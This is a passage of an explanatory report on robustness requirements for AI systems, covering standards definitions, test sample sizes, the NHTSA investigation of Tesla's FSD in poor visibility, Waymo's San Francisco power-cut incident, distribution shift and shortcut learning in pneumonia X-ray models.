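# Robustness as a Requirement for Reliable AI Systems

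## Reliability, robustness and the conditions of use

Reliability is the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Robustness is the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance when inputs or conditions of use change, by accident or by design. Engineers used both terms long before artificial intelligence (AI), but AI systems raise a new difficulty. An image classifier or a language model learns its behaviour from examples, and its developers test it on more examples. The resulting score is evidence of how the system performs on cases like those tested, but much weaker evidence of how it performs on others.

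*Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), defines reliability over a given time and "under given conditions". According to its notes, time can be measured in calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, so long as the unit is clear, and the conditions include the mode of operation, stress levels, the environment and maintenance. A reliability figure has no definite meaning unless those conditions are stated. If a developer reports that a speech recogniser gets 95% of words right, a buyer still needs to know who was speaking, what sort of microphone they used and how much noise there was. The same program might score 99% in a quiet office and 60% in a moving car.

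### How standards bodies define robustness

An older definition of robustness, which ISO, IEC and the engineering society IEEE issued in 2010, covers correct functioning with invalid inputs or in stressful environmental conditions. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of an online guide to systems engineering, still lists it. The definition suits a program that might crash when someone types a date in the wrong format, but a trained model can also fail on valid inputs, such as a clear recording of a dialect that was rare in its training data.

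The definitions for AI are wider. ISO/IEC 22989, the standard for AI terms, defines robustness as the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". The ISO/IEC trustworthiness vocabulary adapts this definition, changing "any" to "a variety of". *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, also uses the milder wording. It treats "generalizability" as another name for robustness and extends it to uses that nobody anticipated at first.

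ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2023), standard number 25059, sets out a quality model for AI systems, which lists the properties that make a product good and groups them into broad characteristics with narrower sub-characteristics. It adds robustness, which was absent from the general software model it builds on, as a sub-characteristic of reliability. It describes robustness as keeping results correct under any circumstances, including when inputs are unseen, biased, invalid or adversarial (designed to make a system err or misbehave). A draft second edition, CEN's *Software engineering* (2025), which the European standards committee CEN is considering in parallel, keeps robustness under reliability, alongside availability, fault tolerance and recoverability.

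Robustness is distinct from accuracy, security and resilience. Accuracy is the closeness of results to the true values, whereas robustness concerns how much of that accuracy survives when inputs or conditions change. Security is resistance to deliberate, unauthorised acts. It includes protection against model theft, even though theft does not change the model's outputs, but excludes the effects of fog and worn sensors, which fall under robustness. Resilience is the capacity to adapt to a disruption, recover from it or degrade gracefully, while a robust system keeps performing through it.

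NIST warns that accuracy and robustness can conflict. As an extreme example, a program that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a fair coin is right half the time in every condition. It is useless, but it counts as perfectly robust under a literal reading of the definitions. A robustness requirement therefore has to specify the level of performance that the system must maintain.

### Three error rates and an example

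The effect of the conditions can be put exactly. Divide the use of a system into conditions c, and let e(c) be the share of cases in condition c on which the system errs. If its developers expect condition c to make up a share p(c) of all use, then:

average error on the expected mix = Σ p(c) × e(c)

If the shares in actual use turn out to be q(c), the same system has a different average:

average error on a changed mix = Σ q(c) × e(c)

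A third quantity is for situations in which somebody chooses the inputs. For each ordinary input x, let S(x) be the set of inputs that could take its place, for instance all images that differ from x by less than a set amount, with x itself among them. Let ℓ(x′) be 1 if the system errs on x′ and 0 if it does not. Then:

worst-case error over the allowed inputs = average over x of [ max ℓ(x′) for x′ in S(x) ]

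If any variant in S(x) fails, the whole case counts as an error. Worst-case error can therefore never be lower than average error on the same inputs, and adding variants to S(x) can raise it but never lower it. How large to make S(x) depends on the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker knows, can change and can try.

A system might be right 99% of the time in condition A and 60% of the time in condition B. If A makes up 95% of expected use and B makes up 5%, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 97.1%, and a developer could publish that figure in good faith. If B rises to 30% of use, accuracy falls to 0.70 × 99% + 0.30 × 60%, or 87.3%, even though the system has not changed. Each ten percentage points of use that move from A to B lower overall accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, so a customer who needs 95% accuracy will get it only while B stays below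 about 10% of use.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), a draft standard on statistical tests of the robustness of neural networks, describes a similar case. Designers plan a system for German speakers, half men and half women, but 80% of the people who use it are men. If the system understands one group better than the other, its overall performance will change.

An attacker who can always bring about condition B reduces the system's average accuracy on ordinary inputs to 60%. An attacker who can also search for inputs on which the system fails will do more damage. If each attempt in B independently has a 60% chance of a right answer, the system makes no error in five attempts only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Searching also works in condition A, where a system with 99% accuracy makes no error in a hundred independent attempts only about 37% of the time.

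### Faults, including malicious ones

Computer engineers had a vocabulary for such failures well before the AI standards. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) uses dependability as the general term for service that users can justifiably trust. It defines reliability as continuity of correct service and lists it as one of five attributes of dependability, along with availability, safety, integrity and maintainability.

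A fault causes an error, which is a wrong state within the system, and a failure occurs when the error reaches the user as incorrect service. An external fault can do harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one take effect. A doctored image that fools a classifier fits this scheme quite well. The image is the external fault, and the classifier's dependence on a misleading pattern in its training data is the vulnerability.

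Avižienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults. This places robustness more broadly than ISO/IEC's quality model does, since a system can maintain its safety or availability, as well as its correct service, despite external faults. These faults include malicious ones, such as intrusion attempts and viruses, as well as cosmic rays, noisy input lines and operators' mistakes. Avižienis and colleagues note that security specialists call a malicious external fault an attack, and they write that people working on dependability had come to see nonmalicious faults as only part of the problem.

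Not every system is expected to withstand every fault. A specification should state how often and how severely a system may fail, for named classes of fault and a given environment of use. Its writer decides which classes to include.

### Is robustness part of reliability?

The argument that reliability requires robustness starts from the definition of a reliable system as one that performs as required under given conditions for a given time. For most useful systems, those conditions are a range of inputs and circumstances that the designers had in mind, called the intended domain. The mix of cases within that domain will vary over time. A system that does well only on the most common cases, or only when cases occur in the proportions its developers tested, will fail under conditions that its specification covers. It therefore has to be robust across its intended domain to be reliable there.

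The case for requiring robustness depends largely on conditions of use varying. If a machine sorts identical parts under fixed lighting for its whole working life, its average accuracy describes its reliability well enough, and a robustness requirement adds nothing. Few of the settings in which people now want to use AI are so constant.

One objection is that attacks are a matter of security rather than reliability. The structure of official documents gives this some support. NIST lists adversarial examples among common security concerns, CEN's draft has a separate entry for "resistance" under security, and Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act names robustness and cybersecurity separately. A better reason is that engineers estimate reliability from how often things go wrong, and an attack has no stable frequency. An input that would never occur by chance can occur every day once somebody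 has found it and shared it. Avižienis and colleagues observe that people who model failure rates usually consider only nonmalicious faults.

That is a good reason to test for attacks differently, using worst-case error where an average would mislead, but not to leave them out of reliability altogether. Whether attackers are among the given conditions depends on what the system is used for. People constantly try to get past a filter that removes banned material from a website, so a filter that fails whenever they try does not perform as required. The case for including attackers is weaker for software that reads scans inside a hospital. ISO/IEC's draft on statistical tests goes further and counts adversarial robustness as robustness within the intended domain. The adversarial examples it considers are indeed ordinary inputs with slight changes.

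Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that unreliable agents threaten security even when nobody attacks them. Agents here are AI models that act through tools such as a browser or a database. The researchers who wrote the response treat robustness as one of four dimensions of reliability.

The other objection is to the words "any circumstances", and it is correct if they are taken literally. For example, a classifier cannot identify objects through a camera with its lens cap on. ISO/IEC themselves note in the quality model that AI systems do not usually give correct results in all the circumstances that people have observed, and Avižienis and colleagues hold that no system is ever totally reliable or secure.

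Demands of this kind can also be expensive. The same researchers cite AAS, a planned replacement for ageing US air traffic control systems, as an example of requirements that were too high. Its specification at first allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, which a new contract in 1994 raised to five minutes. The phrase "a variety of circumstances" avoids demanding the impossible, but it is so loose that two different conditions might satisfy it.

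Listing the circumstances that count makes the requirement workable. The ISO/IEC draft on statistical tests first repeats the phrase "any circumstances" and then narrows it. Assessors have to document the system's intended domain, state whether the assessment concerns behaviour inside or outside it, and set the pass mark in advance. For a recogniser of German as people speak it in Germany, the domain includes background noise, a cheap microphone and borrowed English technical terms, but not Austrian German. Austrian German may still be worth testing, because users should know what will happen if Austrians use the system, but a poor result would not mean that the system had failed the requirement.

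Reliability requires a system to be robust only within its intended domain. In unexpected settings, NIST wants a system to behave in ways that minimise harm to people. That demand is sensible, but it is closer to safety than to reliability.

It is not always clear whether a case falls inside or outside the conditions of use. The draft treats the group of speakers that is 80% male as a case of out-of-distribution robustness, meaning behaviour on inputs from a different distribution, even though each individual speaker is someone the designers had in mind. A buyer who expects performance to hold after such a change would do well to have the range of possible mixes of speakers written into the specification.

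### Better scores and better systems

Even with the conditions settled, somebody has to choose what to measure, and the choice matters more than one might expect. An article from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a study by the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory of more than 500 models on three tasks: recognising animal species, classifying cancer in medical images and identifying land use from satellite pictures. The researchers scored the models on five measures, which they explain with the example of a program that looks for tumours:

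- accuracy on images from the same sensor as the training images
- accuracy on images from other hospitals or other makers' sensors
- the ability to flag something unfamiliar, such as a new type of tumour
- calibration, so that of the images to which the program gives less than a 1% chance of a tumour, fewer than 1% contain one
- accuracy when someone has tampered with the image

Many changes to the training data, model design and training procedure were then tested. Almost every change improved one measure and left the others about the same. For instance, adding slightly edited copies of the training images helped with mildly different data but did not clearly improve calibration or the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

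The main exception was pre-training, in which developers first train a model on a large body of loosely related data and then adjust it to the task. Pre-training improved results across the reliability measures, though the models did slightly worse on familiar images. It raised a combined score by more than 10% over models trained from scratch. Models trained on images together with text did best.

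This evidence comes from image classification and may overstate the problem for today's large models, nearly all of which are pre-trained. The warning still applies, because if measures move independently, published scores may rise while a property that nobody measured stays the same, and performance in actual use often goes unmeasured. The Stanford researchers conclude that policymakers should ask which facets of reliability matter for a given use, rather than look for one test. A hospital with scanners from several makers would care most about the second measure on the list, and might learn very little about it from the other four.

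## How a robustness requirement is written

A usable robustness requirement is written as a robustness claim, which names the system, the behaviour it must keep, the conditions under which it must keep it, and the acceptance criterion, meaning the measured level it must reach to pass the test. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when the test images contain random noise of a stated severity. The result holds only for the condition tested. The same classifier may still fail on blur, fog or a change of lighting, so each of those needs its own test.

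Writing and checking a claim takes seven steps:

1. Name the system.
2. Describe its intended domain.
3. List the perturbations it will meet, meaning defined changes to its inputs or environment that testers can apply.
4. Choose a metric.
5. Set an acceptance criterion.
6. Test each perturbation alone and in combination.
7. Set the date or event that triggers a retest.

### The system and its domain

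"The system" can mean a trained model or the whole product around it. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that failures can come from the way components interact, so tests of the model alone may not support a conclusion about the product. The version of the model also matters, because developers often store a model's numbers at lower precision to run it on a cheaper chip, which can change its answers. The draft ISO and IEC standard on statistical tests, DIS 24029-3, recommends checking that the model still meets the thresholds it met before such a change.

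The next step is to describe the intended domain as a set of attributes with limits. In automated driving, engineers call this the operational design domain, and it can specify road types, places, speeds, times of day, weather and traffic. According to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*, Tesla's guide for emergency crews lists highways, urban roads and rural roads for its Cybercab robotaxi, at different times of day and in moderate rain, fog or snow. This list is a reasonable start, but "moderate" is hard to test. A limit in millimetres of rain per hour, or metres of visibility, would let a tester and the car's software apply the same rule.

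The limits also determine whether a test measures in-domain or out-of-distribution robustness. For the German speech recogniser described earlier, a test with noisy recordings measures in-domain robustness, while a test with Austrian German measures out-of-distribution robustness. ISO lets assessors choose how far outside the domain to test. They might test Austrian German alone, add Swiss German, or try every form of German that the designers left out. Good results with Austrian speakers are only weak evidence that the recogniser will work for Swiss speakers.

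### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

A US investigation of Tesla shows why the edge of the domain matters. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. The system relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view was too poor.

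The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers the first phase, which ended in March 2026. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency's concerns included glare and airborne obscurants such as dust. Tesla started work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

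NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which the trade publication Just Auto says is required before the agency can pursue a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles.

The questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, would work quite well as headings for a specification. NHTSA asks in which kinds of poor visibility FSD keeps driving, in which it hands over to the driver, and which it cannot recognise. For each handover, Tesla must give the time between the hazard coming into view and the system recognising it, and between the alert and the system switching off. The agency also asks how far away FSD can detect objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.

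FSD appears to have handled poor visibility badly when the car had no way to improve it. Wipers can deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness, but neither removes fog or dust. Tesla's internal specification is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it omitted these conditions or the software failed to meet it. Tesla's public statements set no clear limit on the conditions in which FSD can operate. NHTSA quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether this is accurate. Without a defined limit, the software has no point at which to hand control to the driver.

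Crash reports help little on this point. In 99.9% of its reports, Tesla blacks out the field showing whether the road was inside the system's approved operating area, according to ClubAlfa's *Guida autonoma, Tesla segnala gli incidenti mortali e poi censura quasi tutto*, an Italian account of an investigation by the news site Electrek.

A testable requirement would state the visibility at which the system must warn the driver and how long the driver then has to react. At 100 km/h a car travels about 28 metres a second, so it covers nearly 140 metres in the five seconds after a warning. If the cameras can detect obstacles only 80 metres ahead, a warning triggered by detection comes too late to give the driver five seconds.

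NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash in mid-October, describes the investigation as still open, which does not mean the cars have been found defective.

### Finding the perturbations

ISO's draft describes two ways to find the perturbations that belong in a requirement. The top-down way starts from the intended domain and divides it into parts. For an autonomous vehicle, the environment might divide into weather, lighting and road conditions, and weather into rain, fog and snow, each with a range of intensities. The bottom-up way starts from data on actual use, such as failure reports, and uses it to identify kinds of perturbation that nobody had listed.

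ISO recommends starting with the top-down approach, before there is a system to observe. Whoever writes the requirement should state the type of each perturbation, how much it varies and how intense it gets, and justify the choice. They can then correct the list of perturbations using observations made during development.

Both methods have gaps. A top-down list contains only what its writers thought of. A bottom-up list contains only failures that somebody noticed and recorded, some of which will already have done harm. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Writers of a requirement therefore need both methods, and they need good records for the second.

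### Metrics and acceptance criteria

The simplest metric is the drop in performance. Testers measure accuracy, or another measure that suits the task, under normal conditions and again under the perturbation, then take the difference. Under ISO's draft, the system passes if the drop is smaller than a threshold set beforehand.

A robustness requirement should set a minimum accuracy as well as a maximum drop, because the drop alone can mislead. Suppose one system falls from 99% accuracy on clear images to 94% on foggy ones, while another falls from 90% to 88%. The second has the smaller drop, but the first is more accurate in both conditions.

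Another metric is the share of individual test cases that fail. Testers change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, or none, then check whether the output is as expected. In ISO's examples for software that classifies text, swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors should not change the answer, and neither should adding a random web address to the end of a social media post. If testers add a positive phrase to a text, the program's confidence that the text is positive should not fall by more than a set amount.

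These tests take little work because nobody has to label the right answer for each text. But a program that gives the same wrong answer before and after the change will pass, so testers need to measure accuracy separately.

The changes themselves need checking too. In a non-binding guide for companies, AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for the supervision of AI, describes a test of a system that detects false reports. Testers select equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly change 5% of the words in each, and study how the output changes. A random change might remove the word "not" or alter a date, so a different answer could be correct. Someone should read a sample of the altered reports before counting every changed answer as a failure.

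A developer who sets the acceptance criterion after the test can decide that the result was good enough. However, ISO allows a team that starts without a threshold to set one during development, after measuring baseline performance.

### How many tests a requirement needs

A low failure rate takes many tests to demonstrate. Let p be the share of cases in some condition on which a system fails. The probability that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

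(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a run of n clean tests would happen less than 5% of the time. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. If the plan allows some failures, the number goes up:

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Tests if none may fail | Tests if one may fail | Tests if two may fail |
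|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 | about 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,750 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,500 | about 63,000 |

A larger test that allows a failure can be worth running. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is ten times better than a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires, yet it has only about a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. With 4,750 tests and one failure allowed, its chance of passing rises to about 92%. The developer must choose the plan in advance, because adding tests after each failure until the result is acceptable makes the bound on the failure rate too optimistic.

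Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. AESIA's guide tells developers to keep changing a system until it is robust enough. This is a sensible way to develop a system, but it weakens the final test. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If a developer submits ten versions that are no better than this, each to a fresh set of tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reusing the same test cases is worse, since the developer can fit the system to them. The requirement should specify that the final test uses fresh cases and that the developer reports how many attempts came before it.

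The tests also have to be independent. Three thousand frames of video from ten drives are closer to ten tests than to 3,000, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. Ten drives without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26% per drive.

Even a correct bound applies only to the mix of conditions testers sampled. If 30 of 3,000 tests without a failure took place in fog, the upper bound on the failure rate in fog alone is about 10%. If none did, the tests give no bound for fog.

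The bound does not cover attackers either, because they do not choose cases at random. A sticker pattern that makes a car misread a stop sign might turn up by chance on one sign in a million. A test of 3,000 random signs would miss it 99.7% of the time, but someone who knew the pattern could put it on every sign on a street. Testers have to search for such inputs as an attacker would, or obtain a certificate, which is a proof or statistical guarantee that no change up to a given size alters the output.

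Simulation can reduce the number of tests needed to estimate how often rare failures occur. Multi-level splitting, a method cited in ISO's draft, works in stages. Testers first find the inputs that bring the system somewhat closer to failing, then sample more inputs like those, and repeat. If about a tenth of the samples get through each of three stages, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, and a few hundred samples at each stage may be enough for a rough estimate. The method still depends on a realistic model of the perturbation. ISO warns that such statistical methods are "not sound", meaning they cannot guarantee the absence of a failure.

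### Combinations

ISO requires testers to consider each perturbation separately where possible and then to test meaningful combinations. Separate tests show which perturbation causes a loss of performance. Combined tests are necessary because the combined loss may differ from the sum of the separate losses. A camera might lose two percentage points of accuracy in rain and three in darkness but fifteen in rain at night, when headlights reflect off the wet road.

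Nobody can test every combination of perturbations. Ten perturbations make 45 pairs, and with three intensities of each there are 405 versions of those pairs. At 3,000 tests per version, the pairs alone require more than 1.2 million tests. The writer of the requirement has to choose which combinations to include, and sensible candidates are those that are common, that would do serious harm, or that affect the same part of the system.

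Testers should keep results for different parts of the domain separate. ISO requires them to judge each part against its own threshold and to justify how they divide the domain, so that the division does not skew the result. Otherwise, a developer could hide poor results from foggy days among thousands of good ones from clear days.

### Retests and the San Francisco power cut

Evidence of robustness goes out of date. Owotogbe and colleagues attribute this to changes in the data a system receives, in the model itself, and in the conditions of deployment. ISO's draft requires operators to regularly collect data that represent current use and check the system against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. If a model continues to learn after release, operators must test it on both the earlier and the newer data.

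A requirement should set a date for retesting and name events that trigger an earlier retest. New software and new sensors are obvious triggers, but growth can matter too, as it did for Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses there and put traffic lights out across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

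According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but occasionally request a confirmation check before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The requests came in a concentrated spike that created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for a response that they added to the congestion. Waymo temporarily suspended its service in the area and instructed the cars to pull over.

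The missing condition was therefore many dark signals at once, with a whole fleet sending help requests. A test of one car at one dark intersection would not have revealed it. Suppose a support team can answer 60 requests an hour. An outage that produces 20 an hour causes no delay, but one that produces 200 adds 140 unanswered requests to the queue every hour. Waymo's account does not give the actual number of requests or the length of the delays.

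Waymo had set up the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. It said afterwards that it was refining them for its current scale and would give its cars information about regional outages so they could cross more decisively. A requirement could have called for a retest whenever the fleet doubled in size. The test might simulate an outage across a third of the city, with the actual number of cars and support staff, and require the staff to answer 99% of requests within ten seconds.

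### Turning "works in bad weather" into a testable claim

Suppose a town wants to buy self-driving shuttle buses, and its draft contract says that the shuttle "works in bad weather". The buyer and the manufacturer could disagree about what counts as working and what counts as bad weather. The claim below is a version they can test. Its numbers are invented, and a real buyer would have to justify each of them.

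| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| System | Pedestrian detection and braking on the shuttle, with a named software version, cameras and computer |
| Intended domain | Mapped town streets at up to 30 km/h, by day or under street lighting, in rain of up to 10 mm an hour or fog with at least 100 m visibility |
| Perturbations | Rain of 2–10 mm an hour; fog with 100–300 m visibility; darkness; rain in darkness; fog in darkness |
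| Metrics | Share of encounters in which the shuttle fails to detect a pedestrian in its path at least 25 m ahead; median detection distance; needless emergency stops |
| Acceptance criterion | For each of the five perturbations: at most one failure in 4,750 independent encounters, a median detection distance no more than 20% below that in clear daylight, and no needless emergency stop in 3,000 km |
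| Retest | Every year, and after any change to the detection software or cameras, a move to new streets, or a missed pedestrian in service |

The 25-metre detection distance is based on the shuttle's stopping distance. At 30 km/h the shuttle travels about 8.3 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react and then slows by 4 metres per second every second on a wet road, it stops in about 13 metres. Detection at 25 metres therefore leaves a margin of about 12 metres.

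The requirement limits needless stops because a shuttle could otherwise avoid missing pedestrians by braking constantly, which would make it useless as a bus. There is a trade-off between needless stops and missed hazards. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks about updates meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they changed how often the system misses real hazards.

The encounters alone require 23,750 tests, which would take about 790 hours on a test track at two minutes each. A manufacturer would probably run most of them in simulation and use the track to check that the simulated rain and fog affect the cameras as real weather does. A buyer who finds this too expensive can accept a limit of 1 in 100, which takes about a tenth as many encounters, but the contract should then state that weaker figure.

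## How changed data makes a trained system fail

The shuttle contract calls for a retest after a move to new streets, even if the software stays the same. The reason lies in how developers train such software. They start with n examples, each an input x with its right answer y, called the label, and adjust the model f until its average loss is small:

average training loss = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

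Here ℓ measures how wrong an answer is. The examples come from a distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of input and label. Developers then test the model on held-out examples, which come from the same distribution but are not used in training.

This procedure doesn't use Q, the distribution of the data the model will receive in use. Rare inputs have little effect on the average. If night scenes make up 1% of the training images, a model that gets half of them wrong adds only half a percentage point to its average error, so correcting those mistakes barely improves its score, however common night scenes are in use. The model can also lower its average loss by using any pattern that predicts the label under P, whatever the reason for the pattern, but some of these patterns disappear under Q. Held-out examples reveal neither problem, because they also come from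 P.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Probability theory gives two ways to split the joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) × P(x) = P(x | y) × P(y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, defines three kinds of distribution shift using P(y | x), the probability of a label given the input, and P(x | y), the probability of an input given the label.

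| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y \| x) | A car drives more at night, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x \| y) | Pneumonia becomes more common in winter but looks the same on an X-ray |
| Concept shift | P(y \| x) | P(x) | Doctors change what they count as a complication of flu, so the same patient gets a different label |

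Label shift, a change in P(y), usually changes P(x) and P(y | x) as well. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a cough. A cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia, but during an epidemic the probability of pneumonia given a cough might rise a lot, even though the disease causes the same symptoms as before. A developer who assumed covariate shift would keep the old probability and miss cases.

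The direction of cause and effect helps to choose between the two assumptions. Label shift is more plausible when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift is more plausible when the input causes the label. Real changes often combine both shifts. For example, a new hospital may have different scanners and a different share of ill patients. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) notes that critics find pure covariate shift and pure label shift insufficient for common tasks, and analyses shifts that include both.

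### A worked example of label shift

Suppose a test flags 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of healthy ones (its specificity). A clinic uses it on 10,000 patients when 10% are ill, and on another 10,000 when only 1% are.

| | 10% ill | 1% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 5% of 9,000 = 450 | 5% of 9,900 = 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 900 / 1,350 = 67% | 90 / 585 = 15% |
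| Share of all answers that are right | 94.5% | 95.0% |

The model is the same in both columns. Its overall accuracy rises slightly because it does better on healthy patients than on sick ones, and there are now more healthy patients. But most alarms are now false, which will mislead a doctor who has learned that two in three are real.

Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift the probability of each output, given the true label, stays the same. This allows the clinic to estimate how many patients are ill without diagnosing anyone. If π is the share of ill patients, the share of patients who set off an alarm is:

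a = 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π), so π = (a − 0.05) / 0.85

If the share of patients with alarms falls to 5.85%, π is 1%. The method would not work for a test that raised alarms equally often for ill and healthy people, because a would be the same for every value of π.

The clinic can also correct the model's probabilities for individual patients. Using the rule in *Label Shift Estimators for Non-Ignorable Missing Data* (2023), it multiplies the old probability of each label by the ratio of that label's new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the share of patients who are ill has fallen from 10% to 1%, and the model gave a patient a 50% chance of being ill. The products are 0.5 × 0.01/0.10 = 0.05 for "ill" and 0.5 × 0.99/0.90 = 0.55 for "healthy", so the corrected probability of illness is 0.05/0.60, or about 8%.

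Both calculations assume that ill patients look the same as before. If they now arrive at an earlier stage of the disease, the test may catch well under 90% of them, which would make the clinic's estimate of π too low.

### Shortcut learning and the pneumonia X-rays

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with this layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned to classify by position. It could also have separated the training pictures by shape, or by counting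 white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People would use shape, but nothing in the training data favours it over the other two cues.

A held-out test cannot expose a shortcut if the cue also works on the test data. This makes shortcut learning different from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on held-out ones. More data of the same kind does not help, because the position rule would work just as well on a million more pictures with the same layout. Geirhos and colleagues point out that many such cues have natural causes and persist in very large datasets. For example, cows usually stand on grass, and some networks fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

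In the best-known medical example, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. They measured each model's AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

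| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, yet within each hospital it did about as well as the model trained there alone. Its advantage came from comparing patients across hospitals. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH, so a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, using no information about the lungs, scores 0.861. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from either source. One cue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, but most parts of the image were enough on their own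 to identify the hospital.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built sets of 20,000 patients, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varying the rate at each of the two training hospitals. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The shortcut raised the AUC on the training hospitals, which is the score a developer would normally publish, but lowered it at a new hospital.

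This controlled comparison is stronger evidence than the table. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, and the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive more readily. Some of the difference between hospitals may therefore be due to concept shift.

Newer models often transfer better. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, published in September 2026, tested five model configurations trained on one public collection of chest X-rays. Their AUC fell by only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points on two other collections. An October 2025 review of six studies, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, also reports mostly small losses, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.91 for a commercial system that finds prostate cancer.

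Large losses still occur, however. *NeuroPlast* (August 2026) reports that a pneumonia model trained on children's X-rays from Guangzhou fell from 97.9% to 79.5% accuracy on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still caught 99.4% of pneumonia cases and ranked patients well (AUC 0.949), but it raised false alarms for about 41% of the normal images. Resetting the alarm threshold with local cases might recover much of the loss. A skin cancer model in the same study had a more dangerous problem. It was trained on images from Vienna and caught 45.2% of melanomas there, but only 18.6% in Barcelona.

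### Underspecification

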